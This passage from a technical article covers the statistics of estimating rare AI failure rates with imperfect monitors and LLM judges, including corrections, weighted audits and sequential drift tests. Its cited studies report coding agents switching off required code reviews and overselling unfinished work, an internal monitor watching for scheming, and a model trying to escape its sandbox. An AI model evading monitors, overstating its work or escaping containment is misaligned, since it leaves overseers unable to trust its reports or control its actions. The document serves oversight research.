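The monitor from the first section, which has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99%, flagged 1,079 of 100,000 conversations. The correction gives 0.00079 / 0.79, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

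The answer depends heavily on the specificity. This table assumes a flag rate of 1.9% and a recall of 90%.

| Specificity | Estimated failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 98.5% | 0.45% |
| 98.1% | 0% |

Lowering the specificity from 99% to 98.1% reduces the estimate to zero. An error in recall has a much smaller effect. At 99% specificity, a recall of 70% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 1.0% to 1.3%.

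If the flag rate is below the FPR, the prevalence estimate is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its FPR was 3.2%. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so even at a flag rate of 8%, every flag could be a false positive.

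The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty. The researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times, drew new values for recall and specificity each time, and recalculated the estimate. An estimate of zero reported without such an interval can look like proof that something never happens.

### How many labels the correction needs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the same formula to language models that grade other models. The first also proposes a way to divide the labelled examples between the two classes so that the confidence interval is shorter. For rare failures, nearly all of them should be harmless. The variance of the estimate is approximately

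[p(1 − p)/N + b² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)²

where p is the flag rate among N monitored conversations, m₁ is the number of labelled failures used to measure recall, and m₀ is the number of labelled harmless conversations used to measure the FPR. With a recall of 80%, an FPR of 1% and a failure rate of 0.1%, the best division is about 250 harmless conversations for each failure.

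Even with the best division, the correction can need more labels than it saves. Suppose the operator wants a standard error equal to one fifth of the failure rate. Measuring the FPR accurately enough would take about 400,000 harmless conversations. The operator could get the same standard error without a monitor by labelling 25,000 random conversations and counting the 25 or so failures. The correction becomes practical when the FPR is well below the failure rate. At an FPR of 0.04%, about 16,000 harmless conversations would be enough.

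If reviewers have already measured precision on the monitor's flags, there is a simpler formula:

failure rate = flag rate × precision / recall

This method avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and it uses precision measured on the traffic in question rather than on a test set. The operator still needs to know the recall, and can't learn it by reading only flagged conversations. For this reason, Akpinar and colleagues don't estimate how common their eight risky behaviours are in real conversations.

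### Severe misbehaviour by coding agents

The 1.9% in the table comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), in which the research lab Transluce analysed about 8,600 sessions of AI agents writing software. Some sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a collection of sessions from open-source developers' public repositories, and the rest were Transluce's own.

The study looked for two misbehaviours. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by switching off a required code review. In overselling, it leads the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is.

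| Sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The judge was Claude Opus 5, which followed a written rubric for each behaviour. It decided whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

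Transluce tested the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked severe cases by hand and compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. It then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the strongest argument that each severe example was not misbehaviour and decide whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics.

These steps should have reduced false positives, but Transluce doesn't report the judge's recall or specificity, and it doesn't correct the percentages for the judge's errors. If the recall was 90%, the true rate of severe monitor evasion in the SWE-chat sessions could be 1.0%, 0.45% or zero, depending on the specificity.

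Transluce's own sessions provide some evidence about specificity. A judge with a false positive rate of 1.9% would have wrongly reported about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion in these sessions, but Opus 5 reported at most one. However, these sessions contained far fewer cases that could be mistaken for severe ones. The judge found non-severe evasion in only 0.7% of them, compared with 12.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

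Suppose the judge catches 90% of severe evasions but wrongly grades 10% of non-severe ones as severe. The true rate in SWE-chat would then be about 0.5% instead of 1.9%. In Transluce's sessions, the same judge would produce only two or three false severe cases, so finding one or none would not be surprising. Careful human review of the roughly 95 severe verdicts in SWE-chat would show how many are correct.

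The true rate could also be higher than 1.9%. Under the rubric, the judge should label a case severe only if the transcript contains strong evidence, and the researchers found it hard to detect agents that misled users by omission.

The severe cases also came from few people. One user accounted for 41 of them, and without that user the rate would be about 1.1%. Treating sessions as independent gives an interval of 1.5% to 2.3%, which is too narrow. Resampling whole users, as the study of AI reviewers resampled whole papers, would give a more realistic interval. The large difference between the two collections suggests neither rate describes coding agents in general.

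### Auditing flagged and unflagged conversations

A more direct method is to review random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers read 500 of the flagged ones and 5,000 of the others.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
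| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,500 | 51 | | 1,198 |

Each reviewed conversation's weight is the number of conversations it represents. Adding up the weights of the failures gives an estimated total of about 1,200, a rate of 0.12%. The monitor flagged about 1,000 of them, so its recall is about 83%.

Pooling the two samples without weights would give 51 / 5,500, or 0.93%, nearly eight times the weighted estimate. Oversampling flagged conversations is therefore sound as long as the operator weights the samples. It also requires fewer conversations. The standard error here is about 20% of the estimate, and a simple random sample would need about 21,000 conversations, rather than 5,500, to match that.

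The recall estimate is much less certain because it depends on a single failure found among the unflagged conversations. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, which corresponds to between 5 and 1,100 missed failures in the full traffic. Recall could therefore be from 48% to over 99%. If reviewers read 50,000 unflagged conversations and found ten failures, the interval for recall would narrow to between 73% and 91%, but at five minutes each, reading them would take more than 4,000 hours.

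Reviewers' mistakes also matter far more in the unflagged sample. If reviewers wrongly called one in a thousand harmless conversations a failure, they would add about five false failures to the one real one. Because each has a weight of 198, the estimated recall would fall from 83% to 46%. A second reviewer should check every failure found in the unflagged sample before it is counted. This check removes false failures but cannot recover real ones that the first reviewer missed.

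### Using scores to choose what to review

The operator can divide the traffic more finely by giving conversations with higher scores a higher chance of review. Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company draws each item with a probability proportional to

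views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from a safety model, and a larger γ gives it more influence. Pinterest sets both ν and γ to 1. The small positive number ε gives every item some chance of selection, however low its score. To estimate the rate, Pinterest divides each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability. The score therefore affects how many violations the sample contains but not, on average, the estimated rate.

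In simulations where 0.5% of items broke the rules, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At a γ of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because violations with low scores rarely entered the sample and those that did had such large weights that each one changed the whole estimate. In production, using the scores raised the share of violations in samples of the same size by a factor of 6 to 11.

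The method also works when the safety model gets worse. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, and the interval widened by 63%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then be biased unless the operator remeasured the monitor's error rates.

Pinterest has a large language model label the sampled items, so the labels contain errors. At a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% would make the measured rate almost twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the labeller's FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, Transluce could leave its measured rate of 1.9% uncorrected only if its judge's FPR was below about 0.19%.

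People check a random part of each day's sample to measure the labeller's recall and false positive rate. Pinterest draws this part by the same rule as the rest, so the measured error rates apply to the content users see, whereas rates measured on a convenient set of easy examples would not.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine machine labels with human ones. A judge labels all the conversations, and people label a small random sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++, which in words is

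estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 100,000 replies as failures. In a sample of 1,000, people find failures in 10% and the judge flags 13%. The judge's rate is one point higher in the sample than in the full traffic, so the sample seems to contain slightly more failures. With λ = 1, the estimate is therefore one point below the human rate, or 9%. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate is 10%. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, because the same bias appears in both of the judge's rates and cancels.

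The gain depends on how common failures are. The table shows the gain for a judge with 80% recall and a 1% FPR, assuming the best λ and an unlimited supply of machine labels.

| Failure rate | Judge's precision | Variance removed | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 97% | 70% | 3,400 labels |
| 1% | 45% | 35% | 1,540 labels |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 6% | 1,060 labels |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1,006 labels |

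For rare failures, the judge's labels remove a share of the variance about equal to recall × precision, so a judge whose flags are mostly false removes almost none. With λ fixed at 1, as in the original version of the method, such a judge would increase the variance. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the variance would be ten times as large as without machine labels.

The human sample limits the estimate, because 1,000 random conversations contain only about one failure at this rate. Oversampling flagged conversations and weighting the results solves this problem. The weighted audit is closely related to prediction-powered inference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that replaces each of the judge's labels with the average human label for conversations the judge labelled the same way. If the judge only answers yes or no, those averages are the failure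 rates among flagged and unflagged conversations. Weighting them by each group's share of the traffic gives the calculation in the audit table. According to Fiedler, this estimator and PPI++ give the same results in large samples.

If the monitor produces graded scores, we can estimate the failure rate by averaging its predicted probabilities and using human labels to remove the bias. In principle, this works even after resampling. The balanced model in the earlier section predicted an average failure rate of 17.7% when the true rate was 0.1%, and we could use human labels to estimate and subtract the excess of 17.6 percentage points. But with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and no adjustment for the noise, the standard error would be about 0.26 percentage points, more than twice the failure rate. Correcting the probabilities first, or using PPI++ to set a small λ, avoids most of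 that noise.

### When a judge's errors depend on the model

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge to make errors at the same rate in the test and in use. Fiedler tested this with two judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. He summarised each judge's performance as J (recall + specificity − 1), the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B.

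The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any error in the measured rates. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In simulations where J differed by 0.3 between two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw comparison. PPI++ was more stable because it used human labels for each model separately.

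Fiedler recommends reporting J, but a high J isn't enough when failures are rare. The judge with 80% recall and a 1% FPR has a J of 0.79, higher than any in Fiedler's math and biology tests, yet 93% of its flags are false at a failure rate of 0.1%. Suppose a new version of a chatbot fails as often as the old one, but its different writing style raises the judge's FPR from 1.0% to 1.2%. If the correction still used the old FPR, the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.35%.

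Low recall can make the flag rate understate the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring agents during multi-turn transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. Where the judge did flag something, the paper estimates that the true rate was three to six times the flag rate. It treats this as a rough illustration, partly because it measured recall by pattern but flags by turn.

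### When the monitor finds nothing

In one batch, the same judge flagged nothing. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true failure rate, which is true if nobody knows the judge's recall for the unit in question. An operator who knows the recall can still use the absence of flags to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

For a monitor with a recall of r that flags none of n independent sessions, the rule of three limits the failure rate b, with the number of sessions multiplied by the recall:

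b < 3 / (n × r)

If a judge with 20% recall finds no failures in 3,000 turns, this shows that the failure rate is below 0.5%, whereas the same result from a perfect judge would show that it is below 0.1%.

OpenAI has reported such a zero on a much larger scale. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the company monitored tens of millions of its own coding-agent sessions over five months, using a GPT-5.4 Thinking monitor that could see the agents' reasoning and tool use. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many caused by employees deliberately testing the system.

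If there were 20 million sessions, the upper limit would depend on recall as follows.

| Recall for the most severe cases | Highest rate compatible with zero | Cases among 20 million sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.15 per million | 3 |
| 80% | 0.19 per million | 4 |
| 10% | 1.5 per million | 30 |
| 1% | 15 per million | 300 |

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. It also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they notice, and an agent that schemed well would be hard for both people and the monitor to detect.

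Staged misbehaviour is a better test of recall. If OpenAI inserted 50 realistic severe cases and the monitor caught all of them, recall on cases of that kind would be at least 94%, with 95% confidence. Public collections can also help, such as *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for behaviours such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Recall may still be higher on behaviour that researchers have prompted than on behaviour that arises naturally.

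A count of zero failures also applies only to the models and tasks in the sample. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi discusses a later OpenAI disclosure about a model trained to work alone for long periods without giving up. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, it sometimes tried to escape. OpenAI couldn't have established how often a model trained this way would try to escape by monitoring older agents, no matter how many sessions it covered.

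### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI faced the same problems when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. It says that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall.

OpenAI doesn't publish the detector's error rates or say whether it corrected its estimates for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the estimates to about 800 million weekly users, so the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to about 560,000 people. If that 0.07% were an uncorrected flag rate from a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, the corrected figure would be about 180,000.

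False positives can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. OpenAI estimates that a model update reduced responses falling short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. Suppose the measured rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, and false positives made up two percentage points of each figure. The true rate would then have fallen from about 8% to 1.5%, a reduction of 81%. A judge that is more lenient towards the new model's style would instead make the improvement look larger.

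OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these. An operator who wants comparable figures can keep the old conversations and relabel them whenever the definition or detector changes.

### Forecasting rare failures before release

Tests before release usually contain too few examples to show very rare failures, and developers often make them deliberately hard. GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI points out that error rates on such tests are not representative of ordinary traffic, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate after release.

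Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict failures that no test has produced, by extrapolating from the test prompts most likely to cause one. Developers estimate the probability, however small, that each prompt will produce a harmful response, and measure how the highest probability grows as they add prompts. If the highest is 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts, continuing the trend gives 1 in 100 among a million prompts.

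*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers steer sampling towards a model's responses that show the rare behaviour. To estimate the real rate, they have to weight each response by how much the steering changed its probability, just as an auditor weights flagged conversations.

Both approaches assume that the test prompts resemble those users will send. If a new jailbreak spreads after release, prompts that were almost absent from the test can become common within days, and the forecast will be too low.

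## Following the failure rate over time

An operator has to compare periods to learn whether a system is getting worse, because an estimate of the failure rate describes only one. The easiest way is to chart how many conversations the monitor flags each day, but when failures are rare, most of those flags are false.

### Why a chart of flags misleads

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% FPR. If the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the flag rate rises only from 1.008% to 1.016%, or from 10,079 flags a day to 10,158. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 100 in either direction, so nobody would notice the extra 79.

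A small change in the FPR has a much larger effect. If it rises from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because a popular crime series has people asking about poisons, the monitor raises about 1,000 more flags a day. An operator who still used the old FPR to correct the flag rate would conclude that failures had risen from 1 to nearly 14 in 10,000, although the true rate had not changed.

Waiting longer does not solve this. Over a month, the doubling would add about 2,400 flags, more than chance would explain, but a rise in the FPR from 1% to 1.008% would add about the same number. A fall in the FPR from 1% to 0.99% would hide the doubling completely.

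### Finding out what changed

A measured failure rate can change for at least five reasons, and only the first two involve the system actually failing more or less often.

| What may have changed | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | More people ask about drug doses | Run saved prompts through the current system. If it fails on them as often as before, the new prompts are probably different |
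| AI system | The company releases a new version | Give the old and new versions random shares of the traffic |
| Monitor | A supplier updates the model behind an LLM judge | Rescore a fixed set of saved conversations |
| Definition of harm | The policy now covers emotional dependence | Relabel old cases under the new definition |
| Reviewers | A new team is stricter | Mix old cases into the queue, unmarked, and compare the new labels with the old ones |

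Sending each version of the system a random share of the traffic helps distinguish changes in the system from changes in its users, because both versions then receive the same mix of prompts. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) develops tests for continuously comparing two software versions in this way. Running saved prompts through both versions requires less traffic, but the prompts have to include some that have caused failures before, since a few thousand ordinary ones might produce none.

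Before replacing a monitor, the operator can run the old and new ones side by side. If each flags 10,000 conversations and they have 9,000 in common, reviewers can learn which monitor catches more failures by reading only the 2,000 conversations that just one of them flagged.

When the definition of a failure is widened, relabelling has to include conversations that reviewers once judged harmless, because the newly counted failures will be among them. A chart should show the rate under both definitions for the period of the change and then start a new line for the new definition.

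Better record-keeping can also look like a rise in harm. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how US researchers tested a weekly surveillance system on vaccines with known risks. Children seemed to have fewer seizures after an older whooping-cough vaccine than after the newer type, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

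### How many labels a comparison needs

Labelling random conversations avoids the problem of a changing FPR, but it takes a lot of reading. Suppose the operator knows that the old rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 and wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The operator then needs to label about 90,000 conversations, which would contain on average 9 failures at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate. If the operator raises an alarm at 15 or more failures, the chance of a false alarm is 4% and the chance of detecting the doubling is 79%.

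Labeling 90,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 7,500 hours. If the operator also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, each period needs roughly 185,000 labels.

The number of failures in the sample matters more than the number of conversations. About 900 labels would be enough to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 failures in 100. Larger changes also take fewer labels to detect. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 takes about 300,000 labels, but a tenfold rise from the same starting rate takes only 3,000, because even two failures in a sample that small would be unlikely at the original rate.

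An operator can reduce the work by reading mostly flagged conversations. About 1,150 flagged conversations contain 9 failures on average at the old failure rate and 18 if that rate doubles, so reading them reveals a doubling about as reliably as reading 90,000 random ones. The operator multiplies the share of failures among the flagged conversations by the flag rate, which removes the effect of a changed false positive rate.

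This shortcut works only if recall stays the same. Suppose the extra failures are of a new kind that the monitor flags no more often than it flags harmless conversations. If failures then double from 100 to 200 a day, correct flags rise only from 80 to 81.

To guard against this, the operator also has to sample unflagged conversations. If the operator samples 5,000 flagged and 25,000 unflagged conversations and weights them as in the earlier audit, the chance of detecting an ordinary doubling of the failure rate is again about 80%, with a third of the labels that random sampling needs. If all the extra failures are of the new kind, the chance falls to about two in three.

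The saving also depends on what share of failures the monitor catches. If its recall were 20% instead of 80%, even the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged conversations would require only about 13% fewer labels than random sampling.

### Checking every week

An operator who tests for a rise every week gives chance a new opportunity each time. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a software package that estimates quality measures from human and machine labels, gives the probability of at least one false alarm in t independent tests as

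1 − (1 − α)ᵗ

where α is the chance of a false alarm in each test. With α at 5%, the probability over 52 weekly tests is 93%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each weekly test may then give a false alarm only about 0.1% of the time, so detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes more than 200,000 labels a week instead of 90,000.

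Repeating a test as new data is added to the old causes too many false alarms, even though the tests share data and so are not independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a lower confidence bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point quickly passed 10%.

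### Tests that allow continuous checking

Some tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the operator looks. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who bets that the failure rate has risen. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each randomly chosen conversation after a reviewer labels it. To detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000, each failure doubles the money and each harmless conversation multiplies it by about 0.9999. After n labels with k failures, the gambler has

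W = 2ᵏ × 0.9999ⁿ

If the rate is still 1 in 10,000, these bets are fair, so the gambler's wealth W stays at one dollar on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that W ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check W after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If the rate has doubled, W takes roughly 80,000 labels on average to reach 20, though any single run may take far fewer or far more.

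This calculation is the core of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes for counts of adverse drug events. The operator has to choose in advance how large a rise to test for. A variant called MaxSPRT, described in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, uses whatever rise fits best at each look at the data. Its alarm threshold depends on the number of looks, so the operator has to fix that number beforehand.

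Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a chosen probability. Their test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current failure rate exceeds the upper bound on the old rate by more than a tolerated amount. The test doesn't require a guess about the size of the rise, and it allows for drift in the rate during monitoring.

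Reviewers sometimes change their minds about a failure after the operator has counted it. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* addresses the same problem in medical surveillance, where some reported events later turn out not to be real. It adjusts the alarm threshold for withdrawn events. Real events missed in an earlier count can be added to the next one without making false alarms more likely than planned.

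### The delay before an alarm

Reducing false alarms delays the warning when the failure rate does rise. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that makes false claims in 28% of conversations, with an alarm limit of 30%. Each week an LLM judge labels 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. When the true rate did not change, separate weekly tests raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. A confidence sequence raised none in 50 weeks, although its settings allowed up to a 30% chance of one.

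In a second simulation, the true rate began to climb after about week 15. The weekly tests gave their first alarm in week 10, before the rate had started to rise. The confidence sequence gave its alarm in week 38, when the assistant was making false claims in about 55% of conversations.

Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole history. In the simulation, the weekly rate passed 30% in week 18, but the average since launch didn't pass it until week 25. A longer stable period makes this delay longer. If the failure rate doubled after a stable year, the average since launch would take another year to rise by 50%.

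GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts to monitor deployed financial risk models.

Restarting weakens the guarantee, because with endless new tests a false alarm will eventually happen. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a new one starts every week, the guarantee is only that false alarms come at least 20 weeks apart on average. To raise that average to ten years, each test's chance of a false alarm has to be about 1 in 520. The gambler's wealth would then have to reach 520 instead of 20, which roughly doubles the labels needed to detect a real rise.

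### Adding machine labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to shorten the delay by adding machine labels to the human ones. They estimate the failure rate at each step with prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to remove the machine labeller's bias, and then apply the same kind of alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the machine labels are.

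A test of the method used a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each step supplied one human label and 15 machine labels. From step 200 the questions became harder, and the average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, a delay of about 220 steps, compared with about 250 using human labels alone. The alarm came earlier with better labellers, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a much smaller model.

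These tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delay. The errors were also far more common than most harmful outputs. For one of its faster monitors, GLIDE recommends at least tens of human labels in each batch, so that batch averages roughly follow a normal distribution. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, nearly every batch of that size would contain no failures.

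Machine labels can slow detection. Zhang, Cai and colleagues point out that the corrected estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and that this wider range loosens the bound. The method is faster only if the machine labels reduce the variance enough to compensate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge with 80% recall and a 1% FPR reduced the variance by only 6%, which is probably not enough.

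### Estimating a new rate from unlabelled scores

If human labels are too scarce, an operator can try to estimate the new failure rate from the monitor's scores alone. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, do this with expectation–maximisation (EM), a method that repeatedly improves a guess:

1. Start with the base rate for which the scores are calibrated.
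2. Use the odds shift to correct every score for the current guess.
3. Average the corrected scores to get the next guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

The single-signal monitor from earlier, calibrated at a failure rate of 0.1%, gave an average score of only 0.106% after the true rate doubled to 0.2%. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 0.106% raises the average slightly, and repeating the correction with each new average brings the estimate to 0.2% after several dozen rounds.

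Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to artificial test sets with different mixes of the two. When the true share was 20%, EM estimated 21.4%, and when it was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%. The standard alternative, which works like the Rogan–Gladen correction, gave 24.2% and 18.1%. Saerens and colleagues did not test shares below 10%, and an estimate that is off by several percentage points would be useless for a failure rate of 0.1%.

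EM assumes that failures and harmless conversations each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that a weaker condition is enough. Both classes may change, as long as the ratio of each feature pattern's frequency in failures to its frequency in harmless conversations stays the same.

Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that classes stay the same in practice, since a disease can mutate and cause different symptoms. Harmful outputs can change too. If a new kind of failure gets the same scores as harmless conversations, the scores look the same as before, so the EM estimate does not rise. If harmless conversations change instead and the FPR rises from 1% to 1.1%, the EM estimate of the failure rate is 0.23% when the true rate is still 0.1%.

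Another possible assumption is that the calibration curve, the share of failures at each score, stays the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) bases its prevalence estimates on which properties stay stable between data sets. In the example, a rise in the signal's share from 1.08% to 1.16% means a failure rate of 0.2% if each class looks the same as before, but 0.106% if conversations with the signal are still failures 7.4% of the time. The unlabelled scores fit both explanations equally well. Human labels can distinguish them, because the share of failures among conversations with the signal would be 13.8% in the first case and 7.4% in the second. About 130 labels would usually be enough.

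EM also depends heavily on calibration. If the monitor's scores were all a fifth too high, averaging 0.12% instead of 0.1%, EM's estimate would start at 0.1% and settle at 0.40%, even though the failure rate had not changed. Each round raises the estimate to match the average score, then raises the scores to reflect the new estimate.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that this kind of systematic error often remains after temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that stretches or compresses a neural network's scores. They recommend a method that also adds a constant for each class, which for two classes is Platt scaling. They start EM from the average calibrated score on held-out data instead of the share of failures among the labels. In the example, EM would then start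 at 0.12% and stay there. The estimate would still be a fifth too high, but the failure rate would no longer appear to have risen.
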